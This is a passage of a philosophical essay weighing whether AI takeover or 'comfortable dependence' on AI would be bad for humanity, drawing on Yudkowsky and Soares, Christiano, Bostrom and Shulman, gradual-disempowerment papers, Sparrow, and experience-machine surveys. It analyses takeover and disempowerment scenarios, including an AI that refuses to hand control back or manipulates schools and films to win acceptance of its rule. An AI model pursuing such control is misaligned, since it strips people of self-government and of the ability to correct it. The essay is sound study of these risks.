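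The table also assumes that a happy AI civilisation would be ten times as good as a human-led future. But humans could build happy AIs too, and might do so more carefully. If they did so on the same scale, the ideal AI future would be no better than the human-led one, and the expected value in the coin-flip row would fall to 0.125, even if we ignore misery. Barnett notes that few humans are strongly motivated by utilitarian aims, and perhaps humans would never fill the galaxy with happy minds. In that case the total view might favour the AIs, but only if they were more likely than us to do it.

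### Does anything want the joy?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs to do much worse than humans. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the main reason to expect something in the distant future is that somebody wants it there. Humans want joy and would presumably make sure the future had some. An AI that doesn't want joy for its own sake would produce it only if joy happened to be useful.

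They doubt that it would be. The chess computer Deep Blue would not have played better if pleasure and pain had driven it. They guess that a superintelligence could reorganise whole galaxies without feeling anything, and that an AI that started out conscious might remove its own consciousness to save resources. If forced to give a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence cares about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50%, and the chance that it cares about happy experiences lower still.

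Natural selection is a reason for caution about this argument, because it produced happy animals without any aim of making them happy. But it also produced enormous suffering, and if joy is only a side effect, it can disappear once something that uses fewer resources does the same job. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating the kinds of beings worth caring about.

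In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge that they are biased towards their own species. They say they care about minds of every kind and hope humanity will one day build minds that surpass it. But they argue that most possible AIs would not share this tolerance, and that a powerful one might use up the resources every other kind of mind needs. Soares gives the example of an AI that burns humans and aliens for fuel and then fills galaxies with intricate puppet shows. No two shows are alike, but nobody is watching, and the AI feels nothing. No species enjoys this future, so Barnett can hardly call it speciesist to dislike it.

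Yudkowsky and Soares also object to a future in which the AI does value happiness, and covers the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much as it can forever. They consider this an incomprehensible tragedy compared with a future of varied lives and people who care about one another. This objection is harder for a utilitarian to accept. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well, should consider the AI's future close to perfect.

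The fear that missing one ingredient could ruin an otherwise good future is often called the fragility of value. Whether value is that fragile depends on how the ingredients combine. Suppose we score an AI future from 0 to 1 on pleasure, friendship, variety and freedom, and it gets 1 on everything except variety, where it gets 0.05. Its overall score is 0.76 if we average these numbers but 0.05 if we multiply them. People horrified by the tiny, blissful brains seem to be doing something more like multiplying.

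But multiplying can give human-led futures a low score too. If there were ten ingredients and humans scored 0.8 on each, the product would be only about 0.11. Multiplying also seems to undervalue some individual lives, since a hermit with almost no friends can still have a life well worth living. So fragility is a reason to prefer whoever is most likely to notice a missing ingredient and restore it, whether human or AI.

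Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 which AIs would make good successors even if they were *unaligned*, meaning they weren't trying to do what their makers wanted. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* describes the possibility that such an AI could be valuable by its own standards and even by ours. Christiano thought many people are too ready to be happy for AI descendants whatever they choose to do.

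He imagined simulating the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then showing its inhabitants the real world and handing them control of it. He doesn't consider this a realistic plan, but it is an example of AIs that might be worthy successors without anyone having aligned them. He would decide whether to hand over control using a version of the golden rule, giving the simulated people control with the same probability that they would give it to another civilisation if they were in our position. One objection is that the simulated people must be selective too, because if they would give control to anybody, handing it to them is no safer than handing it to a random civilisation. Another is that we might predict an alien society's behaviour badly, and we would only get one try.

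Even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned one, because people could still decide to hand over the world later but could not reverse a handover. He also argued that what an AI wants matters far more than what it feels. If it creates conscious beings for some unrelated purpose, their lives are unlikely to contain much of value, because nobody is trying to make those lives good.

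Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, is keener to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, but only to aligned, coherent and well-tested systems whose values change as they reflect. Like Shiller's argument, this one is for a particular kind of AI, so it does not support an accidental takeover.

### Copying, pausing and deleting

The death-and-suffering measure counts the AIs' deaths and pain but not their joy. Deaths and pain are hard to count in beings that can run at different speeds and exist in several places at once.

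Speed makes accidents much worse. If a conscious program runs at a thousand times human speed, a fault that leaves it in agony for an hour causes about six weeks of suffering from its own point of view. The total suffering also grows with every copy that has the same fault.

To count suffering, we need to know where it begins. Bostrom and Shulman say that digital minds should spend an overwhelming share of their time above the "zero point" between good and bad experience, but note that this point may be hard to identify. Engineers often train AIs with numerical rewards, but we can't identify suffering just by checking whether those rewards are negative. If a task always has the same number of steps, adding 100 to the reward at every step can turn negative rewards positive without changing which strategy is best. The AI could behave in exactly the same way under either set of rewards.

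Deaths are even harder to count. Suppose a company copies a conscious mind in the morning, runs a thousand copies for a day, and deletes all but one in the evening. A simple count gives 999 early deaths. But each deleted copy was almost identical to the survivor, and arguably lost only its memories of one day. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in survival. If so, deleting a copy immediately after making it may deprive it of almost nothing. If two copies lived apart for ten years, they would have different friends and plans, and deleting either would seem much more like killing a person. McMahan's idea that connection to one's future comes in degrees fits these cases better than a simple count.

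The choice of method could determine how we judge a civilisation. If a company held a billion conversations a day, starting a new conscious instance for each one and deleting it afterwards, a simple count of deaths would reach the toll of the painless killing in eight days. The toll would be zero if each instance was instead an episode in the life of a continuing mind.

When an AI has a backup, it is unclear whether switching it off counts as death. Bostrom and Shulman compare running an emulation of someone's brain to waking up from a coma, and they recommend keeping enough information about today's most advanced AIs to reconstruct them. They suggest that it might be reasonable to spend around 0.1% of the budget for running an AI on storage. Switching off a mind with a good backup is more like pausing it than killing it. But if somebody deletes the backup a century later, the pause turns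 out to have been the end of the mind's life, even though nothing changes for the mind when the backup is deleted.

The same reasoning applies to humans if brain emulation is possible. If an AI scanned everyone's brains, painlessly killed them, and later woke them all up inside a computer, it might have caused no permanent deaths, but it would still have done something appalling to people who never agreed to it.

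Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about a future economy of *ems*, or software emulations of human brains, is relaxed about digital deaths. Competition between vast numbers of copies could push their wages down to subsistence, and employers might delete them when better workers became available. Hanson said that almost any competitive future contains a lot of "death" in a broad sense, but that individuals need not often feel terror at the prospect, depending on how they thought about it. He also said that adding trillions of ems with lives worth living to the existing human population sounded good.

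One critic answered that he would rather improve lives than multiply them, and would give up a future containing anyone like himself to avoid a world full of death with little individual choice. Another doubted that the ems' wish to stay alive would show that their lives were good, since people can want to continue a miserable life. Hanson may be right about the terror, though, because a mind that expects another copy to carry on tomorrow might regard its own deletion much as we regard forgetting a dream.

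Its makers could also design it to feel that way, which creates a problem for a measure that counts only *involuntary* early deaths. A company could build a trillion workers that live for an hour, feel no pain, and sincerely agree to deletion at the end. None of this would count as bad under the measure, even if each worker could have had a thousand good years. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent does not reliably protect AIs, especially when somebody has engineered it. They say we should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation. The measure does count misery, but to object to deleting contented workers, we would have to count the years they could have had or say that it was wrong to make them not want those years.

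## Are agency and culture already part of a good life?

The workers in that example are content only because somebody made them that way, and we may naturally suspect that they are missing something. We might suspect the same of people in comfortable dependence. The death-and-suffering measure registers no loss there, but a fuller measure of welfare might, since some theories hold that running one's own life is part of a good life. So the complaint that welfare measures leave out agency and culture applies to only some theories of welfare.

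### Four theories of a good life

*Hedonism* counts only pleasure and pain. On this view, someone living in comfortable dependence on AI has lost nothing if she enjoys AI-written novels as much as she would have enjoyed human-written ones and doesn't mind that an AI chose her career.

Fred Feldman's imaginary philosopher Stoicus is a problem for simple versions of this theory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can have welfare, retells the case. Stoicus wants only peace and quiet, and he gets it, with no sensory pleasure and no pain. If sensory pleasure is all that counts, his life is neither good nor bad for him, yet it seems to go well.

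*Desire-satisfaction theories* explain why. On these theories, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, and Stoicus does. On the standard version, they must actually get it, not just believe they have. A songwriter who wants people to love her songs is worse off if all her fans are bots, even if she never finds out. In comfortable dependence, a resident who wants to help run her town is worse off too, but her neighbour, who would rather go fishing, is not.

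*Objective-list theories* hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A typical list includes friendship, knowledge and achievement, and many lists add *autonomy*, or directing one's own life. If autonomy is on the list, the residents lose something however content they are, though they could still be better off overall. Suppose a typical life in comfortable dependence scores 9 out of 10 for enjoyment and 2 for autonomy, and a typical life in the human-led future scores 6 and 7. The human-led future scores higher, 13 to 11, if the two goods count equally, but comfortable dependence scores higher, 20 to 19, if enjoyment counts double.

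The loss of autonomy may also be smaller than it sounds. In a human-led world of eight billion people, an ordinary voter almost never decides anything important for humanity. If AI took over the parliaments and central banks but let her choose her own job and husband, she would keep most of the autonomy she has now. She would lose a great deal if it made those choices for her too. Similarly, if machines wrote nearly all the songs, a professional songwriter would lose more than someone who only listened, and an amateur could still sing to her friends.

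The *capability approach*, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, focuses on what people are really able to do and be. Someone who is fasting eats as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. The residents would be like the person who is fasting if they could take back the important decisions whenever they liked but preferred not to, and more like the person who is starving if the AI would refuse to give those decisions back, even if they never asked.

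Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes control over one's political and material environment, so by her standard people who can't take back control are deprived. Sen prefers to let public debate decide which capabilities matter most. That approach would make little sense in a world where the public could debate freely but the AI made the decisions.

| Theory | Do the residents of comfortable dependence lose welfare? | Why |
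|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | They enjoy their lives |
| Desire satisfaction, counting actual desires | Only some of them | Some want to make decisions or have an audience, and others don't |
| Desire satisfaction, counting informed desires | Perhaps | They might want more control if they knew what it was like |
| Objective list | Yes, if the list includes autonomy or achievement | These are good for people who don't miss them, though other goods may outweigh the loss |
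| Capability approach | Yes, if they can't take back control | They lack a real opportunity, whether or not they would use it |

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is Nozick's (1974) thought experiment *The Experience Machine*, which asks us to imagine a machine that can make us think and feel that we are writing a great novel or making a friend while we float in a tank with electrodes attached to our brains. We would not know we were in the tank. Other people could have machines too, so nobody would need us outside. If only experiences matter, we should plug in.

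Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and that this shows we care about more than how life feels from the inside. We want to do things, not merely have the experience of doing them, and we want to be a certain kind of person. In a 1989 version he added that we want to choose freely, which nobody in the machine does. He also thought we want contact with reality because it matters. This puts him closer to an objective-list theory than to a desire theory, on which reality would matter only because we want it.

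A desire theorist can agree that most people shouldn't plug in, since most people want a real life. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that a minority do want to plug in, and standard desire theories imply that their lives would go better if they did. Bramble (2016), also titled *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual assumption that the example is a problem only for hedonists.

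Comfortable dependence differs from life in Nozick's experience machine because the residents have real friends and real hospitals, and they may know perfectly well that the AI is in charge. Nozick went on to describe a closer case, a *result machine* that produces in the world whatever results you would have produced yourself, with no need for illusion. He said that what disturbed him most about such machines was "their living of our lives for us".

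### Would people really refuse?

For decades philosophers mostly assumed that Nozick was right about what people would choose. In a 2010 paper, *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the thought experiment. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives so far in an experience machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave it. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told some students nothing about their real lives, and told others that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison or multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

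If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave a machine they are already in, but many of De Brigard's students didn't. He suggested that people prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call *status quo bias*.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove this bias from both sides. He gave first-year students in New Zealand one of seven scenarios. Some read Nozick's original. Others advised a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must now choose one permanently. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine.

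In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that this has people weigh reality against a much more enjoyable life. He gave Boris's choice to 81 people online, but specified that Boris would be equally happy either way. In the conference slides *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested whether people refuse the machine because they don't want to lose their families and friends.

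| Study | Scenario | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life not described | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, really in prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, really rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, machine much more enjoyable | 77 | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
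| Weijers | A place in a machine, family and friends stay out | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers | A place in a machine, family and friends already in their own | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard's study is weak evidence. With 24 people, a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure from about 35% to 72%. He also never gave Nozick's original question to his own students, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to whom he asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the 13%, which makes the reversal look more decisive than it was. Hardly anyone wants to go to prison, so refusing to go there is little evidence about the value of reality. The Monaco result is more surprising, although those students would have been giving up everyone they knew. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still thinks that biases of this kind explain much of the reluctance to plug in.

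The slides also break down the 40-percentage-point difference between answers to Nozick's original question and the one about Boris. Removing distractions, such as worries that the machine might not work, accounts for 16 points. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounts for 12, and making the status quo neutral accounts for the other 12. So on this estimate, status quo bias explains part of the difference, but less than a third.

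Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* tested whether philosophers are less prone to these errors. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers had ignored or embellished part of the story, compared with 39% of other people.

Rowland's result is the best evidence that people think reality is worth something. Its obvious flaw is that participants had to choose one life and couldn't call the two equally good, as a hedonist would. Rowland answers that people also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a better objection, which it calls the freebie problem. Even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality when both lives are equally pleasant, in case reality matters too. So the result may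 show only that people won't give up reality for no reason.

Together, the two Boris studies suggest that many people value reality but would trade it for a much more enjoyable life. Rowland proposes this reading, but one study's participants were students and the other's were online workers, so the two groups weren't comparable.

The results about families suggest that some of what looked like attachment to reality was attachment to particular people. People living in comfortable dependence keep their families, so this objection to the tank doesn't apply to their way of life. Similarly, when Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people happier without changing how they perceive the world, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%.

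None of these studies isolates the effect of control, which would require keeping the friends, the hospitals and the happiness the same and varying only who makes the decisions. Weijers unintentionally came close. In a 2011 version of the Boris scenario, people in the machine really made autonomous decisions, and 60% of 124 students recommended the machine. In a later version, people only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and 55% of 77 students recommended it. The difference could easily be chance, and the students came from different years, so it is at most a hint that people care less about having control than about feeling that they have it.

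### Wanting only what you can have

According to a simple desire theory, the neighbour who would rather go fishing loses nothing, but he may prefer fishing because nobody like him has had a say in anything for generations. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when someone comes to want only what they can have. Jon Elster's standard example, in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, since the fox doesn't choose to change his mind or notice that he has.

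Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to be content with very little, so their contentment is weak evidence that they are doing well. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. The widows were probably not so much healthier, and had more likely learned not to think of their own health as something to complain about.

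People could become content with comfortable dependence in a similar way. If they stopped wanting to govern themselves because the AI would never let them, they would closely resemble the fox. It would be worse if the AI used their schools, films and conversations to make them accept its rule, because it would then be creating the satisfaction that everyone judged it by. But children who grew up under good AI government might simply never want to run things. Few people in cities today wish they could grow their own wheat, and nobody worries that circumstances shaped that preference.

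The same suspicion applies to people's love of self-government. Humans have always had to make their own decisions because nobody wiser was available. Perhaps we learned to value the struggle only because we could never avoid it.

An example of Parfit's shows why a desire theorist can't just count satisfied desires. Somebody offers to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure, causes no harm and is always available. Every morning you will have an intense desire for it, which you will satisfy at once. This adds thousands of satisfied desires to your life without seeming to improve it. Parfit suggested instead counting people's preferences about their lives as a whole, and most people would prefer not to be addicts. That solves the drug case, but an AI that can shape small desires can probably shape preferences about whole lives too.

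Another answer is to ask what the residents would want if they were fully informed and had lived both ways. If they would still choose dependence, the theorist can say that they have lost nothing. But all their information might come from the AI, and years in charge might change their tastes so much that they could no longer speak for their earlier selves. The most convincing version of the test would be to let the residents run things for twenty years, with a guarantee that they could hand control back, and then decide. If the AI refused to allow this, everyone would have a reason to doubt that the residents' contentment was their own.

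Desire theorists could instead ignore desires formed in the wrong way, such as those produced by manipulation. But they would still have to count desires formed through ordinary adjustment. A runner who loses a leg and takes up chess has also adapted her desires to her circumstances, and she clearly still gets something from chess. A theory that drew this distinction would count something besides whether people get what they want, and would move closer to an objective list that includes autonomy.

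A stricter desire theorist can accept that the contented residents are well off and say that the loss fell on an earlier generation, who wanted to keep control and lost it. That loss is real and may be large, but it would stop growing once those people had died, and after a few centuries of contentment it would be a small part of the total.

### Sen's case against counting only welfare

Sen also argued that even complete information about welfare would not be enough to judge an outcome. In a 1979 paper, *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, he imagines one person who is hungry and another who has plenty to eat. In one alternative, the well-fed person has to give up some food. In another, nobody shares any food, but the hungry person, a sadist, tortures the other. Sen supposes that the torture raises the hungry person's welfare and lowers the other's just as much as the redistribution of food does.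 Anyone who looks only at welfare must then say that the two changes are equally good.

An objective-list theorist could answer that the figures can't be the same, because torture is bad for someone apart from its effects on their pleasure and desires. This reply is reasonable, so Sen's example works best against the narrower ideas of welfare that economists generally used. Anyone who gives this reply should also accept that losing control can be bad for someone who is perfectly content.

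In his Dewey Lectures of 1984, Sen distinguished a person's well-being, or how their own life goes, from their *agency*, which is their ability to pursue whatever goals they have reason to value. These can include goals that do nothing for them. Suppose a retired teacher spends ten exhausting years trying to save a dying language, though she would be healthier and happier in her garden. An AI designed only to improve her well-being would encourage her to garden instead, ignoring what she is trying to do with her life.

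A more helpful AI might save the language for her. Sen separates two things that people might mean by freedom. One is effective power, which is whether things turn out as a person would choose. The other is control, which is whether the person does the choosing. Residents with an obliging AI could have a lot of power in this sense and almost no control, much like the users of Nozick's result machine. For many purposes power is enough, since few patients want to take out their own tumours. If the teacher only wants the language to survive, the AI can give her everything she wants. If she wants to be one of the people who kept it alive, it can't. (It is a further question whether people under the power of even the kindest ruler are unfree.)

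### Good for people, or good anyway?

Agency and culture could matter because they are good for people. An objective-list theorist can say they are good for everyone, and a desire theorist can say they are good for those who want them. The death-and-suffering measure would then be too narrow, but a better account of welfare would fix this without giving up welfarism. On this view, enough health, friendship and pleasure would make up for losing control, so people could be better off in comfortable dependence. The view also gives no objection to peaceful replacement, since people in that future can run their own lives and make their own culture until the last of them dies.

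The alternative is that agency and culture matter even when nobody is worse off without them. Someone might think it bad for human self-government or a long musical tradition to end, whatever the effect on anyone's welfare. This view would explain unease about both futures, but it conflicts with welfarism and with the principle that a loss has to be a loss to somebody.

Most surveys can't distinguish between these views. In 2021, Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives it constant, pure pleasure. Only 5.3% said this was a good future that we should try to bring about. The rest may have thought it would be bad for those in it, or that it would be a waste of a universe even if it was wonderful for them.

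Suppose that everyone in comfortable dependence has a better life than they would have had in the human-led future, even after we subtract whatever they lose by not being in charge. Someone who values agency and culture only for what they add to people's lives should then choose dependence. Anyone who would still refuse it must think that agency and culture matter in some other way.

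## Is losing control bad for people who live well?

Some people would refuse comfortable dependence because machines that are kind today might not stay kind. Others would refuse it even if the machines were certain to stay kind, because they think people should run their own affairs. Only the second group believes that control is valuable for its own sake. The death-and-suffering measure can cover the first group's worry, since it counts whatever harm eventually comes to powerless people, but it doesn't count powerlessness itself.

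### What disempowerment means

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales) distinguishes three conditions that people might mean by losing control. *Domination* means living under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over the players, but doesn't dominate them if they accept the coach's decisions and benefit from them. *Incapacitation* means losing the ability to build a good life, for instance because food or friendship has become too hard to get. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation, which is close to what this debate usually calls disempowerment.

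A future can involve one of these conditions without the others:

| Future | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable dependence on an AI that nobody can overrule | Yes, even if the AI never uses its power | No | Yes |
| People govern Earth while AI runs the rest of the galaxy | Only if the AI could also interfere on Earth | No | Mostly |
| One human rules everyone through obedient AI | Yes, by a human | Depends on the ruler | No |
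| AI takes the land and energy that people live on | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

The third row may be surprising because Bales counts a single dictator's whims as human influence. Humanity therefore isn't disenfranchised if one person uses machines to rule everyone else. Few people who worry about losing control would find that reassuring. They presumably value some kind of self-government, which requires more than having a human in charge.

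Bales mostly asks whether powerful AIs would bring about these conditions, not whether the conditions are bad. He points out that an AI can gain power without humans losing anything. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more influential, but the patients can also do more than before. The greatest danger comes from AIs with unlimited ambitions, which would always have a use for more land and energy. Bales considers the case for expecting such AIs speculative.

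### Losing control without a takeover

Bales writes about AIs that seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it.

Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or refusing to buy things. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these institutions can't work without people. A café sells coffee to a nurse because she has money, and she has money because a hospital needs her work. The economy meets her needs reasonably well, although nobody designed it to. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of the country's output has gone to pay for labour.

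Governments have depended on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. This gives rulers a reason to educate people and to listen to them. Governments that can fund themselves with oil instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government with AI companies to tax and AI soldiers to defend it would need its citizens even less than an oil state does. It might also be able to predict and prevent protests.

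If AI does most work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human managers will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human generals may fear losing a war. So people could lose control even if nobody wants them to, because companies and countries are trying to keep up with their competitors.

Using one institution to protect people from another is also hard. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. That replaces people's wages, but it makes them depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on them.

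In the milder outcome, which the paper calls *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but decide less and less. This is roughly how comfortable dependence might come about. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet even basic needs while the world keeps getting wealthier.

People could move from the milder outcome to the worse one while their incomes were rising. For example, suppose the economy grows a thousandfold and humans' share of its income falls from 100% to 1%. Humans are then ten times richer in total, but there is no more land than before. If AIs and humans spend the same fraction of their income on land, humans end up with 1% of the land. That is about 190 square metres each, including deserts and mountains, which is too little to feed a person with present farming methods.

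### Would powerless people come to harm?

If disempowerment leads to this, anyone who counts only deaths and suffering has a strong reason to prevent it. Whether disempowerment would lead to this is disputed.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, argues that humans would still own companies and machines after they stopped earning wages. If AIs also earned money, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people. The notes also question how the few dozen people in charge of the leading AI companies and states could lose control if truthful superintelligent advisers could warn them. The notes estimate that *all* humans losing power to AIs that do what their makers intend is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

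That is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose power, but it isn't much comfort to people outside the few dozen. According to the notes, most citizens could still lose their influence in the way the paper describes. They would then depend on the generosity of whoever owned the machines.

Owning capital may not protect people for long either. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that Europe's aristocrats owned most of the wealth and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost their dominance within about two centuries. Their wealth was mainly in land, while most of the growth went to firms in new industries such as railways and steel. Today's investors might find it just as hard to buy a share of whatever becomes valuable after AI takes over the economy.

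*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also expects governments and companies to lose their incentive to care about people once there is AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a human can). It nevertheless describes this as "not a risk about insufficient material comfort", because governments could easily afford to pay everyone an income. But without that incentive, governments that could afford the payments might still stop making them.

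Even a small chance that AIs would stop caring about people becomes serious over a long enough period. Suppose people cannot replace a kind AI government, and each year it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ceasing to care about them. The chance that it does so within a thousand years is 63%. Human governments turn cruel far more often than that, but people have often removed them, partly because even cruel governments needed people to work and fight.

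*Gradual Disempowerment* mostly supports this kind of worry. It does say that losing economic control would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life fell. But "potential" might just mean the even better lives people could have had, which would make this a loss of welfare. The paper also says that a world where AIs make most of the culture and people still enjoy it is "not obviously bad in and of itself". Anyone who thinks powerlessness is bad even if it never hurts anyone needs a further argument.

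### A kind master

Sparrow (2023) provides one in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. It relies on Philip Pettit's *republican* theory of freedom, which is named after a tradition in political thought, not the American party. On this theory, one person dominates another if they can interfere in some of the other's choices and nothing forces them to respect the other's interests.

An enslaved man whose owner never gives him orders can do as he likes, but only because his owner lets him. Pettit would say the man isn't free. Laws do interfere with people, but Pettit thinks they are compatible with freedom if citizens can effectively challenge them.

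People in comfortable dependence are in the same position as the man with the easygoing owner. A superintelligence could presumably outwit any attempt to restrain it, so these people would be free only as long as it let them be. Sparrow concludes that they would be its pets, however well it treated them. Even if the AI asked them what they wanted before doing anything, they would have no way to stop it if it ignored their answer.

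Sparrow argues that even if engineers gave the AI a permanent desire to serve people, people would remain in its power, because it could still hurt them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI were designed to be unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

This is the least convincing part of Sparrow's argument. If an AI can never want to hurt anybody, it isn't clear in what sense it is able to hurt them, and Sparrow admits that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. The bare ability to interfere also seems too common to make people unfree. Any ten of my neighbours could overpower me if they decided to. A republican can answer that the neighbours would have to conspire and then face the police, whereas the AI could act alone and nobody could punish it. That is a real difference, but it suggests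 that domination is a matter of degree.

*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already dominates the people who use it. If so, some domination is compatible with a fairly good life, and we need to know how bad the domination is as well as whether it exists.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow that losing control might not be so bad. He imagines that luxury has corrupted humanity, which decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that can't act against human interests lets this happen, while an AI that can act against them prevents it. The second AI dominates humanity, but Luck thinks the future with it is better. He says we should want *optimal* freedom, which allows somebody to interfere when that is right.

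He also compares the AI to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would dominate us in the same way, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that God doesn't exist. Some people do hope that, but many religious people would be glad to live under a perfectly good master. They might also be glad to live under an AI if they were equally sure it was good.

Since the AI in Luck's story overrules humanity as a whole, his example bears on both collective and individual freedom. But it shows only that something else can matter more than freedom from domination, and Luck himself describes what humanity gives up as a loss of freedom. The AI in his story also uses its power to protect aliens from humans. In comfortable dependence, the AI uses the same power to decide how people should run their own schools, which seems harder to justify.

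### Does anyone need us?

Yudkowsky makes a different complaint about life under kind machines in *Amputation of Destiny*, which discusses the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. Superintelligent Minds run its ships and cities, and its people live for about four hundred years in perfect health. The one desire the Culture can't satisfy at home is the wish not to feel useless, so it sends missions to help less advanced societies.

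Yudkowsky thinks these missions don't solve the problem, because the Minds could do the work better and faster. He compares the people who go on them to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who are supposedly the heroes of a war that a magical lion wins for them. He asks whether you would prefer to live in a world with the same health, wealth and freedom but no Minds. He expects many people would, because they "need to be needed".

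Yudkowsky also writes that if getting rid of suffering were the whole point of living, "you might as well eliminate life and be done". This applies to the death-and-suffering measure, which ranks an empty world as highly as a happy one, the conclusion he wants to avoid. A defender could answer that the measure is a way to judge futures and doesn't tell anyone what to live for, but it would still rank the two worlds equally.

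His question about the Minds has the same problem as Rowland's version of the experience machine, because people give up nothing by removing the Minds. In reality, removing them might mean giving up medicine that only a superintelligence could discover, and nobody would withhold a cure for leukaemia so that cancer specialists could still feel useful.

John Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia* also deals with life after machines take over human work, and Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* extends the problem to leisure. *David Udell's Shortform* summarises its premise as a world where machines are better than we are at our hobbies as well as our jobs. Someone who wanted to understand physics could ask a benevolent AI to put the knowledge painlessly into her head, so working through a textbook would mean choosing to suffer needlessly.

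That seems too pessimistic about achievement. People still enjoy getting better at chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. Hikers climb mountains that have a road to the top. An achievement has to be difficult for the person who attempts it, but there can be a quicker way to get the same result.

Usefulness is easier to lose. After AI takes over the hospitals, a surgeon can still practise her skills on simulated patients, but no one's life will depend on her. Some people would still be useful to those who loved them. A widow may want a visit from her own son even if a machine is better at conversation. Kulveit and colleagues expect even these relationships to face competition from endlessly patient AI companions.

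If AI cures major diseases and explains how life began before humans do, humanity as a whole would lose the chance to achieve these things itself. Few people alive today would have contributed to them, so most would lose little from their own careers, though they may be sorry that no human will ever do them.

It is less clear that usefulness is good in itself. If people feel useless and miserable, the death-and-suffering measure already counts their misery. If they don't, it is unclear whether they are missing anything. Yudkowsky suggests that a society with powerful Minds could create people with "a different emotional makeup", who wouldn't mind that something above them was doing all the important work. He offers this as a solution for new people, not as an excuse to alter those already alive. But if it is a solution, usefulness is valuable mainly to people who want it, and a desire theory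 of welfare can count it without treating it as good in itself.

### Governing ourselves

A community might also have a right to run its own affairs. Suppose a large country annexes a small island and governs it honestly and competently. Wages rise, the hospitals improve, and the islanders can live and worship as they please, but the mainland makes all the laws. Most of us would think the annexation wronged the islanders, even if they were happier than before.

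The complaint is that the islanders have lost something they had together, which none of them could have had alone. It doesn't depend on what happens to each islander. Many of them never voted and won't miss being able to.

This argument may explain unease about comfortable dependence better than arguments about domination or purpose do. It also fits people's attitudes to ancient conquests. Few people mourn the loss of independence of Mercia, an Anglo-Saxon kingdom that became part of England, presumably because people who live there now vote in the country that absorbed it. People living in comfortable dependence would never get an equivalent vote, so time wouldn't repair their loss.

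One objection is that humanity, unlike the island, isn't a community. It has never had a common government, and people in Peru have no say in how the United States regulates AI. But the argument still applies to the thousands of communities that partly govern themselves, because comfortable dependence would put an end to all of them.

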